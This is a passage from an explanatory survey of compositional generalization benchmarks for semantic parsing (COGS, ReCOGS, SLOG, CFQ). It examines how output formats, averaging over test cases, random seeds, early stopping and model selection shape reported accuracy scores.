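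`dog(x_1) AND try.agent(x_2,x_1) AND try.xcomp(x_2,x_4) AND sleep.agent(x_4,x_1)`

`dog(31); try(8) AND agent(8,31) AND xcomp(8,52) AND sleep(52) AND agent(52,31)`

The label for the dog could be any number, as long as both `agent` clauses use the same one, so Wu and colleagues score the outputs by semantic exact match.

Both models still scored near 100 percent on the in-distribution test set and now got at least some answers right in every case. But ReCOGS was harder than COGS in some respects. On modified subjects, the LSTM averaged 13.4 percent and the Transformer 4.5 percent, while Bruns measured 19.7 percent for the same Transformer with position-based numbers. Both models did considerably better overall when Wu and colleagues restored those numbers.

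Position-based names make the task harder by requiring symbols that training never covered, but they also make it easier because a model can get the number for "dog" from its place in the sentence. With random names, the model has to reuse the number it gave the dog earlier. Wu and colleagues consider this a fairer test of meaning, since keeping track of who is who is part of interpreting a sentence. That is reasonable, but the notation also requires the model to assign and track arbitrary numbers, which people don't need to do to understand a sentence.

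### Formulas without variables

Another option is to remove variables altogether. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, did this because the kind of grammar they used to generate extra training data cannot handle variables. "Camila gave a cake in a storage to Emma" becomes

`give ( agent = Camila , theme = cake ( nmod . in = storage ) , recipient = Emma )`

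which has 21 symbols, compared with 63 in the original notation. The modifier also sits inside the phrase it belongs to, as in the sentence. T5 scored 89.8 percent on COGS in this format, and 99.5 percent with the extra training data. Wu and colleagues list T5 at 83 percent with the original formulas, though that result comes from a different study, so the notation may not account for the whole difference.

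Wu and colleagues object that the new formulas do not always preserve meaning. "A zebra needs to walk" becomes

`need ( agent = zebra , xcomp = walk ( agent = zebra ) )`

Nothing in this formula links the two zebras. Suppose one zebra needs another zebra to walk, but no zebra needs itself to walk. The formula is then true, because a zebra needs a zebra to walk, but the sentence is false. The format also cannot express "A zebra saw itself" or "Every zebra ate its meal". Wu and colleagues therefore call the high scores on this format partly illusory. They don't reject every notation without variables, since work in combinatory logic shows that an adequate one exists.

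Qiu and colleagues describe their conversion as "deterministic and reversible", which holds within COGS because Kim and Linzen excluded sentences that repeat a noun. Two occurrences of `zebra` in a formula therefore always refer to the same zebra, and a program can restore the link. A reader who doesn't know about this exclusion could take the formula to describe two zebras. A model still has to identify who does the walking, so a high score on this format is good evidence that it assigns the right roles in COGS sentences. The score doesn't show that the model could distinguish two zebras in the same sentence.

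Researchers continued to use the variable-free format after the objection. *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) uses it for COGS, and *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports results on a variable-free version of SLOG. So two scores with the same dataset name may come from models that had to produce quite different output formats.

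### The risk of score-chasing

A reviewer of the ReCOGS paper worried that it might encourage "LF hacking", in which researchers keep reformatting the logical forms to gain a few more points. Wu and colleagues agreed that this was a risk but thought such experiments could be productive for now. They argued that reformatting does not compromise the test if the new formulas are true in exactly the same situations as the old ones. Consistent improvements may then show which representations of meaning suit a model, and failures that persist under every format probably point to deeper limitations.

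This is a good defence of deleting `x` and `_`, which changes only how the model writes its answer. It does not cover changes to the training sentences, which produced the largest gains on the structural cases. Joining two training examples adds no deeper nesting, so the nesting cases still test what Kim and Linzen intended. But adding "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" gives the model a modified subject in training, and we can't tell from the equivalence of the formulas whether the test of modified subjects is still the same test.

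## What an average over test cases hides

The generalization score for COGS is an average over 21 cases with 1,000 sentences each, and 18 of those cases are lexical. If L is a model's mean accuracy on the lexical cases and S its mean accuracy on the three structural cases, the overall score is

A = (18L + 3S) / 21 = (6L + S) / 7

A model that gets every lexical sentence right and every structural sentence wrong scores 85.7 percent. Because lexical accuracy L cannot exceed 1, structural accuracy S must be at least 7A − 6, where A is overall accuracy. An overall score of 95 percent therefore implies at least 65 percent on the structural sentences, and 90 percent implies at least 30. A score of 85.7 percent or less, such as the 81 to 84 percent of Fu and Liu's fine-tuned language models, is compatible with getting every structural sentence wrong.

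All nine sequence-to-sequence models that Wu and colleagues list score 0 percent on modified subjects, and only one scores above 12 percent on either nesting case. The Transformer of Csordás and colleagues scores 95 percent on the lexical cases and 0 percent on each structural case, for 81 percent overall, as the formula predicts.

The formula is also useful for checking published tables. In the same list, a version of BART has 80 percent for both its lexical mean and its overall score, but its entries imply an overall score of 69. The entries for a model by Ontañón and colleagues imply 45 percent, not the 48 listed. The 63 percent for Kim and Linzen's Transformer does fit its lexical mean of 73, but both figures come from the training set with 100 exposure examples. On the standard set, Kim and Linzen's published results for the lexical cases average only 41 percent. The row for a model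 by Conklin and colleagues also seems to use the larger training set, since its 75 percent matches the score that Weißenhorn and colleagues give for 100 exposure examples. They give 66.7 percent for the standard set.

### Similar averages, different abilities

In *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser*, Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller (2022) trained the AM parser on the standard COGS training set, with word vectors from the pretrained model BERT. The parser's overall score was within about a point of the Transformer's.

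| Model | Modified subjects | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | Lexical mean | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Csordás and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 81% |
| AM parser with BERT | 59% | 100% | 36% | 82% | 80% |

If the lexical and structural groups counted equally, the scores would be 48 and 74 percent. The official weights reflect only how many cases of each type Kim and Linzen happened to write. The comparison favours the AM parser in one respect, because it used pretrained vectors and the Transformer did not. Without them, the parser's overall score falls to 60 percent, but it still gets every nested clause right.

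Kim and Linzen's own models differ in a similar way. The table, sorted by the Transformer's score, gives their accuracy in each case with one exposure example per word.

| Case | Transformer | LSTM, one direction | LSTM, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active verb in the passive ("bless") | 99% | 48% | 45% |
| Common noun from object to subject ("cockroach") | 87% | 51% | 28% |
| Agent noun as subject of a verb like "freeze" ("cobra") | 69% | 56% | 31% |
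| Passive verb in the active ("squeeze") | 61% | 49% | 19% |
| Verb without an object gains one ("bake") | 61% | 60% | 5% |
| "Shipped the cake to John" to "shipped John the cake" | 58% | 79% | 7% |
| Theme noun as subject of a verb like "giggle" ("hippo") | 50% | 87% | 74% |
| Theme noun as subject of a verb like "paint" ("hippo") | 45% | 87% | 74% |
| Name from object to subject ("Charlie") | 45% | 4% | 2% |
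| "Teleported Liam the cookie" to "teleported the cookie to Liam" | 45% | 75% | 16% |
| "The glass shattered" to "Liam shattered the glass" | 38% | 26% | 3% |
| Common noun from subject to object ("hedgehog") | 31% | 18% | 5% |
| Name from subject to object ("Lina") | 30% | 6% | 0% |
| Isolated common noun as subject ("shark") | 17% | 3% | 2% |
| Isolated common noun as object ("shark") | 6% | 1% | 5% |
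| Isolated name as subject ("Paula") | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Isolated name as object ("Paula") | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Isolated verb as infinitive | 0% | 7% | 23% |
| Modified subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nested clauses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nested prepositional phrases | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The Transformer scores 35 percent overall and the one-directional LSTM scores 32 percent. But the LSTM is about 40 points ahead on the two "hippo" cases, and the Transformer is 41 points ahead on "Charlie".

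The lexical cases also differ greatly from one another. "Cockroach" and "Charlie" both move from object to subject, but the Transformer got 87 percent right with "cockroach" and 45 percent with "Charlie." Kim and Linzen found this surprising because a name takes fewer steps to translate than a common noun. They suggest that names may be harder because they are rarer in the dataset. The specific word chosen may also matter.

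Three of the Transformer's zeros are in lexical cases, so a zero does not always mean a problem with structure. With 100 exposure examples, its accuracy rose from 0 to 89 percent on the isolated verb and from 6 to 82 percent on "shark" as an object. Its accuracy stayed at 0 on the structural cases, but the added examples had no information about those cases, so this contrast alone cannot show that new structures are harder.

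Three later sequence-to-sequence models, all from 2021 and trained on the standard set, provide better evidence. Weißenhorn and colleagues split the lexical cases into 16 ordinary ones and two in which a name has to appear as an object. The models averaged about 100 percent on the 16 and 64 to 92 percent on the two with names. All three still scored 0 percent on modified subjects.

### Parsers with composition built in

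Kim and Linzen concluded that higher scores would require a stronger structural bias than Transformers and LSTMs have, and suggested trying tree-structured models. The AM parser has such a bias. For "The boy wants to sleep soundly", a network first gives each meaningful word a small graph. The graph for "wants" has open slots for who wants something and what they want. The network then predicts a tree that connects the words, and two fixed rules, Apply and Modify, turn the tree into a graph for the whole sentence. Apply fills a slot, so "boy" becomes the one who wants. Modify attaches an optional addition, such as "soundly" to "sleep".

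LeAR, a parser by Liu and colleagues (2021), also builds a tree of operations, but its operations are specific to the dataset, and it is trained with reinforcement learning to choose among them. The table shows results from Weißenhorn and colleagues, who reran LeAR.

| Parser | Exposure examples | Modified subjects | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | Lexical mean | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
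| AM | 1 | 38% | 100% | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| AM, distance feature | 1 | 26% | 100% | 98% | 61% | 63% |
| AM, distance feature, BERT | 1 | 72% | 100% | 97% | 76% | 78% |
| AM, distance feature, BERT | 100 | 78% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| LeAR | 1 | 93% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The parsers had considerable help. For the AM parser, Weißenhorn and colleagues converted the COGS formulas into graphs, which don't record the order of a formula's clauses. A program then converted the parser's graphs back into formulas and restored the order, so the network didn't have to number variables or end long formulas. They also added the distance feature, which tells the parser how far apart two words are, so that it could learn the COGS convention that a prepositional phrase modifies the noun just before it. Nested clauses didn't need this feature because a verb like "said" has only one slot for a clause,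 whereas a noun can take any number of modifiers.

According to Weißenhorn and colleagues, LeAR ignores the difference between "the" and "a", which the other models must mark with an asterisk. Its published code also checks the parser's internal representation instead of the final formula, so its 99 percent score comes from a slightly easier task.

The parsers' success shows that a learner with suitable assumptions can learn to solve the structural cases from the COGS training data. It is weaker evidence about why the sequence-to-sequence models fail, because the parsers also avoid the difficulties of the output format. Weißenhorn and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that had models produce a sentence's syntax tree instead of its meaning. Both models had 100 exposure examples per word.

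| Model | Modified subjects | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, writing the tree as a sequence | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Neural Berkeley Parser, which builds trees directly | 84% | 95% | 98% |

BART's 1 percent on modified subjects is the most informative result. Variable numbering and sentence length can't explain it, since syntax trees contain no variable numbers and these sentences are not especially long. The trees also label "the cake" and "the cake on the plate" as the same kind of phrase, which should have made the generalization easier. BART's failure supports Kim and Linzen's diagnosis that such models lack a structural bias. When BART instead received the correct tree as input and had to write the COGS formula, its overall score rose only from 82.7 to 85.9 percent, mostly because it handled names better.

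The title *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* is stronger than these results support. They show that building composition into a parser works on COGS, but other methods may work too. T5, an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model, reached 99.5 percent when trained with examples that Qiu and colleagues generated from a grammar.

Modified subjects are hard even for the AM parser. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", it typically predicted that the house screamed, while BART predicted that the baby screamed the tray.

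### SLOG, a benchmark of structural cases

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends COGS because the many lexical cases in COGS can make models look better than they are. It has 17 structural cases, 14 of them new, with 1,000 test sentences each. Many of the cases involve a gap, a place where a phrase would stand in an ordinary statement. In "What did Emma see?", for example, the gap comes after "see".

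| Group | Cases | Training | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting | 6 | Depths 0 to 2 and depth 4 | Depth 3, and depths 5 to 12 |
| Modified phrases in new roles | 4 | Noah saw the cat that froze. | The cat that froze smiled. |
| New gap positions | 2 | What did Emma see? | Who did Noah give the cake to? |
| New kinds of question | 5 | What did the cat see? | What did Emma say that the cat found? |

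The nesting cases add centre embedding, in which one clause interrupts another, as in "Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased". Testing on depth 3 after training on depth 4 helps separate the effect of unfamiliar depth from that of unfamiliar length. In response to criticism by Wu and colleagues, Li and colleagues also added 200 standalone modified phrases, such as "the cat on the table", so that the model sees modifiers with low position numbers. The main score is a form of semantic exact match.

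The SLOG training set has 32,755 examples, which matches the sum of the figures in the paper: 24,000 sentences from COGS, 8,515 new sentences, the 200 standalone phrases and 40 isolated verbs. Wei describes it as identical to the COGS training set, but COGS has 24,155 training examples. Wei also says it contains no relative clauses or questions, but SLOG adds both. Wei gives 32,755 as the training set size for the COGS results too, so the perfect scores on nesting in those results probably come from a system trained on nesting of depth 4.

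In 2023, Li and colleagues reported scores of 27 percent for a Transformer trained from scratch, 41 for T5, 40 for the language model LLaMA and 71 for the AM parser. All four scored over 99 percent on the in-distribution test set. The table compares three of these results with those of two systems that Wei published in 2026. One learns from data how to combine words. The other, described in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, has fixed rules for combining them and uses either BERT or the newer pretrained model DeBERTa to choose a grammatical type for each word. All figures are percentages.

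| Case | T5 | LLaMA | AM parser | Wei, learned rules | Wei, fixed rules, BERT | Wei, fixed rules, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| Nested prepositional phrases, depths 5–12 | 17 | 21 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 98 |
| Nested clauses, depth 3 | 61 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 19 | 82 |
| Nested clauses, depths 5–12 | 5 | 12 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 65 |
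| Centre embedding, depth 3 | 64 | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Centre embedding, depths 5–12 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 99 |
| Indirect object with prepositional phrase | 54 | 71 | 90 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Subject with prepositional phrase | 1 | 29 | 58 | 0 | 93 | 95 |
| Indirect object with relative clause | 37 | 55 | 74 | 100 | 78 | 96 |
| Subject with relative clause | 0 | 30 | 56 | 5 | 62 | 52 |
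| Relative clause with indirect-object gap | 0 | 3 | 0 | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Question about indirect object | 0 | 74 | 41 | 0 | 71 | 100 |
| Question about subject, active | 98 | 93 | 100 | 99 | 78 | 92 |
| Question about subject, passive | 100 | 15 | 100 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
| Question about direct object of a verb like "give" | 99 | 9 | 29 | 0 | 96 | 100 |
| Question with modified phrase | 37 | 21 | 56 | 41 | 74 | 85 |
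| Question reaching into an embedded clause | 25 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 85 |
| Overall | 41 | 40 | 71 | 67 | 76 | 91 |

T5's and LLaMA's overall scores are less than a percentage point apart. But on questions about the direct object of verbs like "give", T5 scored 99 percent and LLaMA scored 9 percent. On questions about the indirect object, T5 scored almost 0 percent and LLaMA scored 74 percent.

Length accounts for part of the difficulty with nesting. None of the Transformer-based models got any sentence right when the correct formula was longer than 229 symbols, the length of the longest one in training. They also did poorly on more deeply nested sentences whose formulas were within that limit. On these, T5 got 37 percent right for prepositional phrases, 18 percent for clauses and 0 percent for centre embedding.

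The output format also affects scores. When Li and colleagues switched to formulas without variables, T5's overall score rose from 41 to 73 percent, and its score on subjects with prepositional phrases rose from 1 to 73 percent. They still recommend the original formulas, but T5's near-zero score with them does not prove that it cannot interpret a modified subject.

The AM parser scored 0 on questions that reach into an embedded clause because the correct tree has crossing connections, and this version of the parser can only build trees without them. Another version that allows crossings scored 36 percent on these questions but did worse on most other cases.

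### The 2026 results by case

With BERT, Wei's fixed-rule system is five points ahead of the AM parser overall. It leads by an average of 30 points on the five cases with modifiers in new roles or a relative clause with an indirect-object gap, but trails by an average of 32 points on the six nesting cases. Wei attributes this pattern to the system's grammatical types, which, unlike the AM parser's rules, specify whether a word combines with something to its left or to its right.

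These group averages also depend on a few cases. The 30-point lead is an average of differences that total 149 points, and 97 of those points come from relative clauses with an indirect-object gap, where the AM parser scores 0. Nested clauses account for 164 of the 192 points that make up the deficit on nesting. The system did well on deep prepositional phrases and fairly well on centre embedding, so its main weakness with BERT is clauses introduced by verbs like "said", rather than nesting in general. Wei acknowledges that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of direction, because the two systems also differ in their decoders, training methods and sets of types.

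Wei's fixed-rule system also relies on considerable prior knowledge. It has 26 types and 37 rules for combining them. Wei added one of the types to handle relative clauses with an indirect-object gap, which is one of the 17 test cases, so the high score on that case is partly due to hand design. The choice of pretrained model made a bigger difference to the overall score than the system's lead over the AM parser. The score was 91 percent with the large version of DeBERTa and 70 to 80 percent with the eight other models Wei tried.

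Even the score for one case can be an average of success and failure. Wei's learned-rule system got 41 percent on questions with modified phrases. Wei sorted these 1,000 sentences into ten patterns by the question word's role, the verb's voice and whether there was a relative clause. The system got all 414 sentences in six patterns right and all 586 in the other four wrong. The failures were active-voice questions about an object, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?"

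SLOG's training set includes questions like "What did Emma see?", so Wei's explanation of these failures cannot be right as it stands. Wei attributes them to a lack of questions in the training data, which would mean the system never saw a question word replace a verb's object. The division into complete success and complete failure does not depend on this explanation.

Li and colleagues found a similar mixture in T5's 54 percent on indirect objects with prepositional phrases.

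| Sentence type | T5 |
|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | 98% |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | 51% |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | 10% |

In the last type, "the mat" comes between the verb and "fish". All the models tested tended to do worse when another noun separated a verb from one of its arguments.

### What to report besides the mean

For COGS, a paper should at least give the accuracy for each of the 21 cases and separate means for the lexical and structural groups. Weißenhorn and colleagues also recommend reporting structural accuracy separately. When a case has an intermediate score, a breakdown by sentence type can show whether the model fails at random or on one construction.

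The paper should also state the version of the training set, the output format and the scoring rule. For a parser with built-in rules, readers need to know which parts of the grammar its designers supplied, and whether a program fixes the clause order or ignores words such as "the". Publishing the raw outputs of every run would let other researchers recompute the scores under a different scoring rule and look for patterns the authors did not consider.

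## Random seeds, stopping rules and model selection

A published score on COGS or CFQ is usually an average over several training runs as well as over test cases. Runs that differ only in their random seed score nearly the same on an in-distribution test set, but on a generalization set their scores can differ by more than those of different architectures.

### How far runs differ

Kim and Linzen trained each model on COGS five times. The table gives each model's mean accuracy and standard deviation over those runs, and includes two other sizes of Transformer. The last column is a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean, calculated from the published figures.

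| Model | Test set, mean | Generalization set, mean | Standard deviation | Interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9.5 million parameters | 96% | 35% | 6 | ± 7.4 |
| LSTM, one direction | 99% | 32% | 6 | ± 7.4 |
| LSTM, both directions | 99% | 16% | 8 | ± 9.9 |
| Transformer, about 5 million parameters | 95% | 37% | 14 | ± 17 |
| Transformer, 45 million parameters | 95% | 20% | 26 | ± 32 |

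Every run of every Transformer scored above 90 percent on the in-distribution test set, so those scores did not predict the large differences between the largest model's runs on the generalization set. Accuracy also varied widely between runs in most of the 21 cases, except where it was close to zero. The Transformer's accuracy on "bless" in the passive was near 100 percent in every run, but its few mistakes were mostly wrong verbs in some runs and a mixture of errors in others.

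Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a similar spread across ten seeds in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*. In their method, an update that helps on one batch of training sentences also has to help on a second batch of similar sentences. With one version of this method, a Transformer scored between 54 and 73 percent on the generalization set, depending on the seed, and averaged 64.9 percent. An LSTM trained with the same version averaged 36.4 percent. Both models averaged 99.7 percent on the in-distribution test set.

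Wu and colleagues suspect that some of the variation comes from words with a single training example. "Paula" appears in one of the 24,155 training examples, and a model's accuracy on it may depend on when the model sees that example. Their LSTM averaged 69 percent on "Paula" as a subject over 20 runs, with a 95 percent interval of 52 to 86, which implies a standard deviation of about 40 points. Runs spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent would have a standard deviation of about 29, so many of the runs must have scored near one end or the other. For example, fourteen runs at 95 percent and six at 8 percent would give about the same mean and standard deviation.

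### Error from sentences and error from runs

A score also depends on which test sentences the program happened to draw. For an accuracy p on n independent sentences, the 95 percent interval is roughly

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.35 and n = 21,000, the 95% binomial confidence interval is ±0.65 percentage points. This reflects how much the same trained model's score would vary on new sentences from the same grammars, but does not include variation from retraining the model or replacing "hedgehog" with another noun.

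For the variation between runs, the interval around the mean of k runs with standard deviation s is

± t × s/√k

where t is 2.78 for five runs. A standard deviation of 6 gives ±7.4 points, more than eleven times the error from sentences. A standard deviation of 26 gives ±32. The ratio between the two kinds of error depends on the model and the size of the test set. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a language model, the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error. The paper treats repeated runs as a control condition, since they show how much scores change when the recipe stays the same.

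The Transformer's 35 percent and the one-directional LSTM's 32 percent are too close to tell apart. The 3-point difference has a standard error of 6 × √(2/5) = 3.8 points, so its 95 percent interval runs from about −6 to +12. Counting only the error from sampling sentences would make the difference look decisive, at more than six standard errors. Having an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points would require about 63 runs of each model.

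Over five runs, the bidirectional LSTM scores 19 points lower than the Transformer, with an interval of about 9 to 29 points, which is enough to show that it does worse. The large Transformer scores 15 points lower than the standard one, but the standard error of that difference is 12 points, so five runs are not enough to establish that it is worse.

These calculations assume that accuracies follow a bell curve, which is clearly wrong for the large Transformer, because its interval runs from −12 to 52 percent and no model can score below zero. The standard deviation is also uncertain. Even with a bell curve, an estimate of 6 from five runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 3.6 to 17.

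When Csordás and colleagues changed the seed in the published COGS code from 1 to 2, accuracy fell to 2.5 percent, more than five of the reported standard deviations below the mean. They also found that results depended on the type of graphics processor, so using the same seed does not guarantee the same score.

### Runs that fall into two groups

A mean and standard deviation are especially misleading when runs cluster around two different scores. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this with far more runs than the COGS and CFQ papers. In one experiment, they trained 80 Transformers per setting on a small artificial fragment of English, with tasks that included turning statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The question examples fitted both the grammatical rule of English and a simpler word-order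 rule. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, a model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 100 percent and one that always follows the word-order rule scores 0.

When 90 percent of the other training sentences favoured the grammatical rule, most of the six-layer models scored 100 percent and some scored 0. The three-layer models clustered around 70 percent. A mean of 70 percent could therefore come from models that all apply the rules inconsistently, or from a mixture of models that each apply one rule consistently. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) had already linked the inconsistent outcomes in this task to evidence for competing rules in the training data.

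Exact match could exaggerate such a division, because a small change in a model's probabilities can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues tested this with addition, training 200 models of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40 digits. They then replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any symbol in the answer, where loss is higher when the model gives the correct symbol a lower probability. The runs still formed two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring was not the only cause. This makes it less likely that exact match alone produces the LSTM's extreme results on "Paula", although the tasks are quite different.

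Pretrained models can show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of Qwen2.5, a language model, and continued its training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mix, the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups. One group scored close to 0 percent because its models had not learned the answer format, and the other scored 25 percent, the level of guessing, or higher. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around 25 percent or higher.

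Five runs are too few to show reliably that scores fall into two groups. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents to operate websites, and on the hardest task about 40 percent of ten runs scored near 9 percent and the rest near 80. The mean would be about 52 percent, far from either group. A statistical test for more than one peak gave p = 0.38 with five runs and p = 0.07 with ten. The second value is still above the usual threshold of 0.05, but a two-group model fitted the scores much better than a one-group model. If the true proportions are 40 and 60 percent, about 9 percent of five-run experiments would have every run in the same group and report a small standard deviation.

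*Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports similar collapses in small models trained to imitate larger ones. It has only three to six runs per setting, though it cites a recommendation of at least ten for estimating the variance of fine-tuned models.

### The mean, the median and the best run

The mean estimates the expected score of a new run of the same recipe, so it is the natural choice for comparing two training methods. The median describes a typical run and is less affected by one or two collapsed runs. The two can differ considerably. On the SCAN length split with a limit of 26 actions, Csordás and colleagues report a median of 61 percent for their Transformer with relative positions in one table and a mean of 72 percent (standard deviation 21) in another.

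The best run shows what a training recipe can achieve, but its score tends to rise with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of five runs will average about 7 points above the mean, and the best of ten about 9. For one version of Conklin and colleagues' method, the best seed reached 73 percent and the mean was 64.9, compared with a mean of 58.6 for the ordinary Transformer. Comparing the best seed with the Transformer's mean would have made the improvement look like 14 points instead of 6.

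A lucky seed may also do worse on new data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained image classifiers and measured the share of images for which a proof guarantees that no small change can alter the answer. It compared each seed's results on two test sets. The correlation was at least 96.6 percent for handwritten digits but as low as 31.1 percent for a dataset called Mars Frost. Researchers who choose the best seed on one test set therefore need a second test set to measure how good it is.

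### Variation between splits

In CFQ, the algorithm that makes the maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits also makes random choices. Keysers and colleagues report 17.9 ± 0.9 percent for the Transformer over their three MCD splits, while Csordás and colleagues report 20 ± 14 percent for theirs. The ± figures measure different things. The 0.9 comes from a 95 percent confidence interval based on repeated runs, which leaves out the differences between splits. The 14 is a standard deviation and matches the result of pooling Csordás and colleagues' runs on all three splits, where their Transformer scored 40, 10 and 11 percent.

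The narrow interval applies only to these three splits. If they are treated as a random sample of all the MCD splits the algorithm could have made, the original Transformer's scores (34.9, 8.2 and 10.6 percent) give a 95 percent interval of about ±37 points for the mean over all such splits. More seeds would not narrow this interval much, since nearly all of its width comes from having only three splits. Two models can still be compared on the same three splits, because both are tested on the same questions.

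COGS has only one standard training set, so nobody can estimate from its published scores how much results depend on that particular set. A new draw from the grammar would have different sentences and might introduce a different noun in place of "hedgehog". *Teach it to stop, not just to click* shows how to measure such effects by combining three independent training sets with eight seeds each. The seed accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data and from differences between runs that neither factor explained. The training data in that study were recordings of the agents' own attempts, which may vary more than sentences from a fixed grammar.

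### Early stopping

Kim and Linzen measured the loss on the in-distribution development set every 500 steps (a step is one update of the model's weights) and stopped training when it had not improved for five checks in a row. Early stopping is a standard way to avoid overfitting, but on COGS the models soon do almost perfectly on in-distribution sentences while their accuracy on the generalization set is still rising.

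When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 35 to 65 percent. In some of their own experiments, the checkpoint that early stopping would have chosen was less than half as accurate on the generalization set as the final one.

Csordás and colleagues reached 81 percent with several further changes. They kept the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, constant and turned off label smoothing, which trains a model to keep some probability on wrong symbols. They also changed how the model combines the vector for a word with the vector for its position. The original code multiplies the word vectors by the square root of the number of entries in each, then adds the position vectors. They instead divided the position vectors by that square root and changed the initial weights. The table compares Transformers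 from three papers, with standard deviations over runs.

| Transformer | Training | Runs | In-distribution accuracy | Generalization accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Linzen | Early stopping | 5 | 96% | 35 ± 6% |
| Conklin and colleagues, ordinary training | 6,000 steps | 10 | 99.5% | 58.6 ± 3.7% |
| Csordás and colleagues, word vectors scaled up | 50,000 steps | 5 | 100% | 78 ± 3% |
| Csordás and colleagues, no scaling | 50,000 steps | 5 | 100% | 62 ± 6% |
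| Csordás and colleagues, position vectors scaled down | 50,000 steps | 5 | 100% | 80 ± 0% |

With batches of 128 examples, 6,000 steps cover the training set about 32 times, and 50,000 steps about 265 times. Other settings also differ between the papers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training time. But the last three rows show that one technical choice can change accuracy on the generalization set by 18 points, even among models with perfect in-distribution accuracy.

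The original score of 35 percent therefore partly reflects when training stopped. The stopping rule alone accounts for 30 of the 46 points between 35 and 81. Kim and Linzen concluded that high accuracy on COGS was beyond the capacity of the models they tested. The later Transformer's 95 percent on the lexical cases contradicts this conclusion, though its 0 percent on the structural cases is consistent with it.

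Longer training also seems to make Transformers more consistent. Wu and colleagues trained a Transformer for 300 passes through the data. Its overall accuracy over 20 runs was 81.3 percent, with an interval of ±0.6, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Their LSTM, trained for 200 passes, still had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

This problem affects the CFQ results less. Keysers and colleagues trained every model for a fixed 35,000 steps. With the same number of steps and similar settings, Csordás and colleagues raised the average MCD score only from 19 to 20 percent.

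### Why loss and accuracy can rise together

Csordás and colleagues found that early stopping can fail even when it uses loss on the generalization data, because on both COGS and the first MCD split of CFQ, that loss rose during training along with accuracy.

Loss and exact match can both rise because the loss depends on the probability the model gives to each correct symbol, while exact match depends only on which symbols the model writes. The loss for one symbol is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct symbol. If the model already writes a wrong symbol and becomes more confident in it, p falls and the loss rises, but the exact-match score doesn't change.

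Suppose a model has to choose one symbol for each of ten test sentences. Early in training, it gets three right, giving the correct symbol a probability of 0.6 in each, and gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.2 in the other seven. Later, it gets five right, giving the correct symbol a probability of 0.99 in each, but only 0.001 in the other five.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average loss on right answers | Average loss on wrong answers | Average loss overall |
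|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 0.51 | 1.61 | 1.28 |
| Late | 50% | 0.01 | 6.91 | 3.46 |

Csordás and colleagues found this pattern on the first MCD split. They divided the test questions into those the model answered correctly at some point in training and those it never did. The loss fell on the first group but rose by a larger amount on the second. A stopping rule based on loss would have chosen a less accurate model, so they recommend selecting models by accuracy even when generalization data are available.

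### Which data to use for tuning

Researchers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers, and in-distribution scores are little help in choosing them. Conklin and colleagues' ordinary Transformer scored 99.5 percent on the in-distribution test set, and the version of their method whose generalization scores ranged from 54 to 73 percent across seeds scored 99.7. The difference is about six sentences out of 3,000, while the two models' mean generalization scores, 58.6 and 64.9 percent, differed by about 6 points. Tuning on the generalization data would make it much easier to tell settings apart, but it would also fit them to the combinations that the test is supposed to keep hidden.

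CFQ comes with a validation set for each MCD split, drawn from the same distribution as the test set. Keysers and colleagues nevertheless tuned on a random split, and they recommend that others do the same. In their view, this measures how well a model generalizes to an unknown test distribution. Settings chosen on the MCD validation set would carry information about the test distribution, so the scores would instead show whether an architecture can be made to generalize in one particular way.

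Csordás and colleagues object that an in-distribution validation set cannot measure progress during development, because nearly all reasonable models score perfectly on it. Without a separate validation set for generalization, researchers are likely to use the test set, as Csordás and colleagues had to do themselves. They studied early stopping on the COGS generalization set, and for each model they reported the best-performing way of scaling the embedding vectors. This probably did not inflate their COGS result much, because the best method varied very little between runs. If the methods differed only slightly and the runs were noisy, the same practice would favor methods that happened to get good runs.

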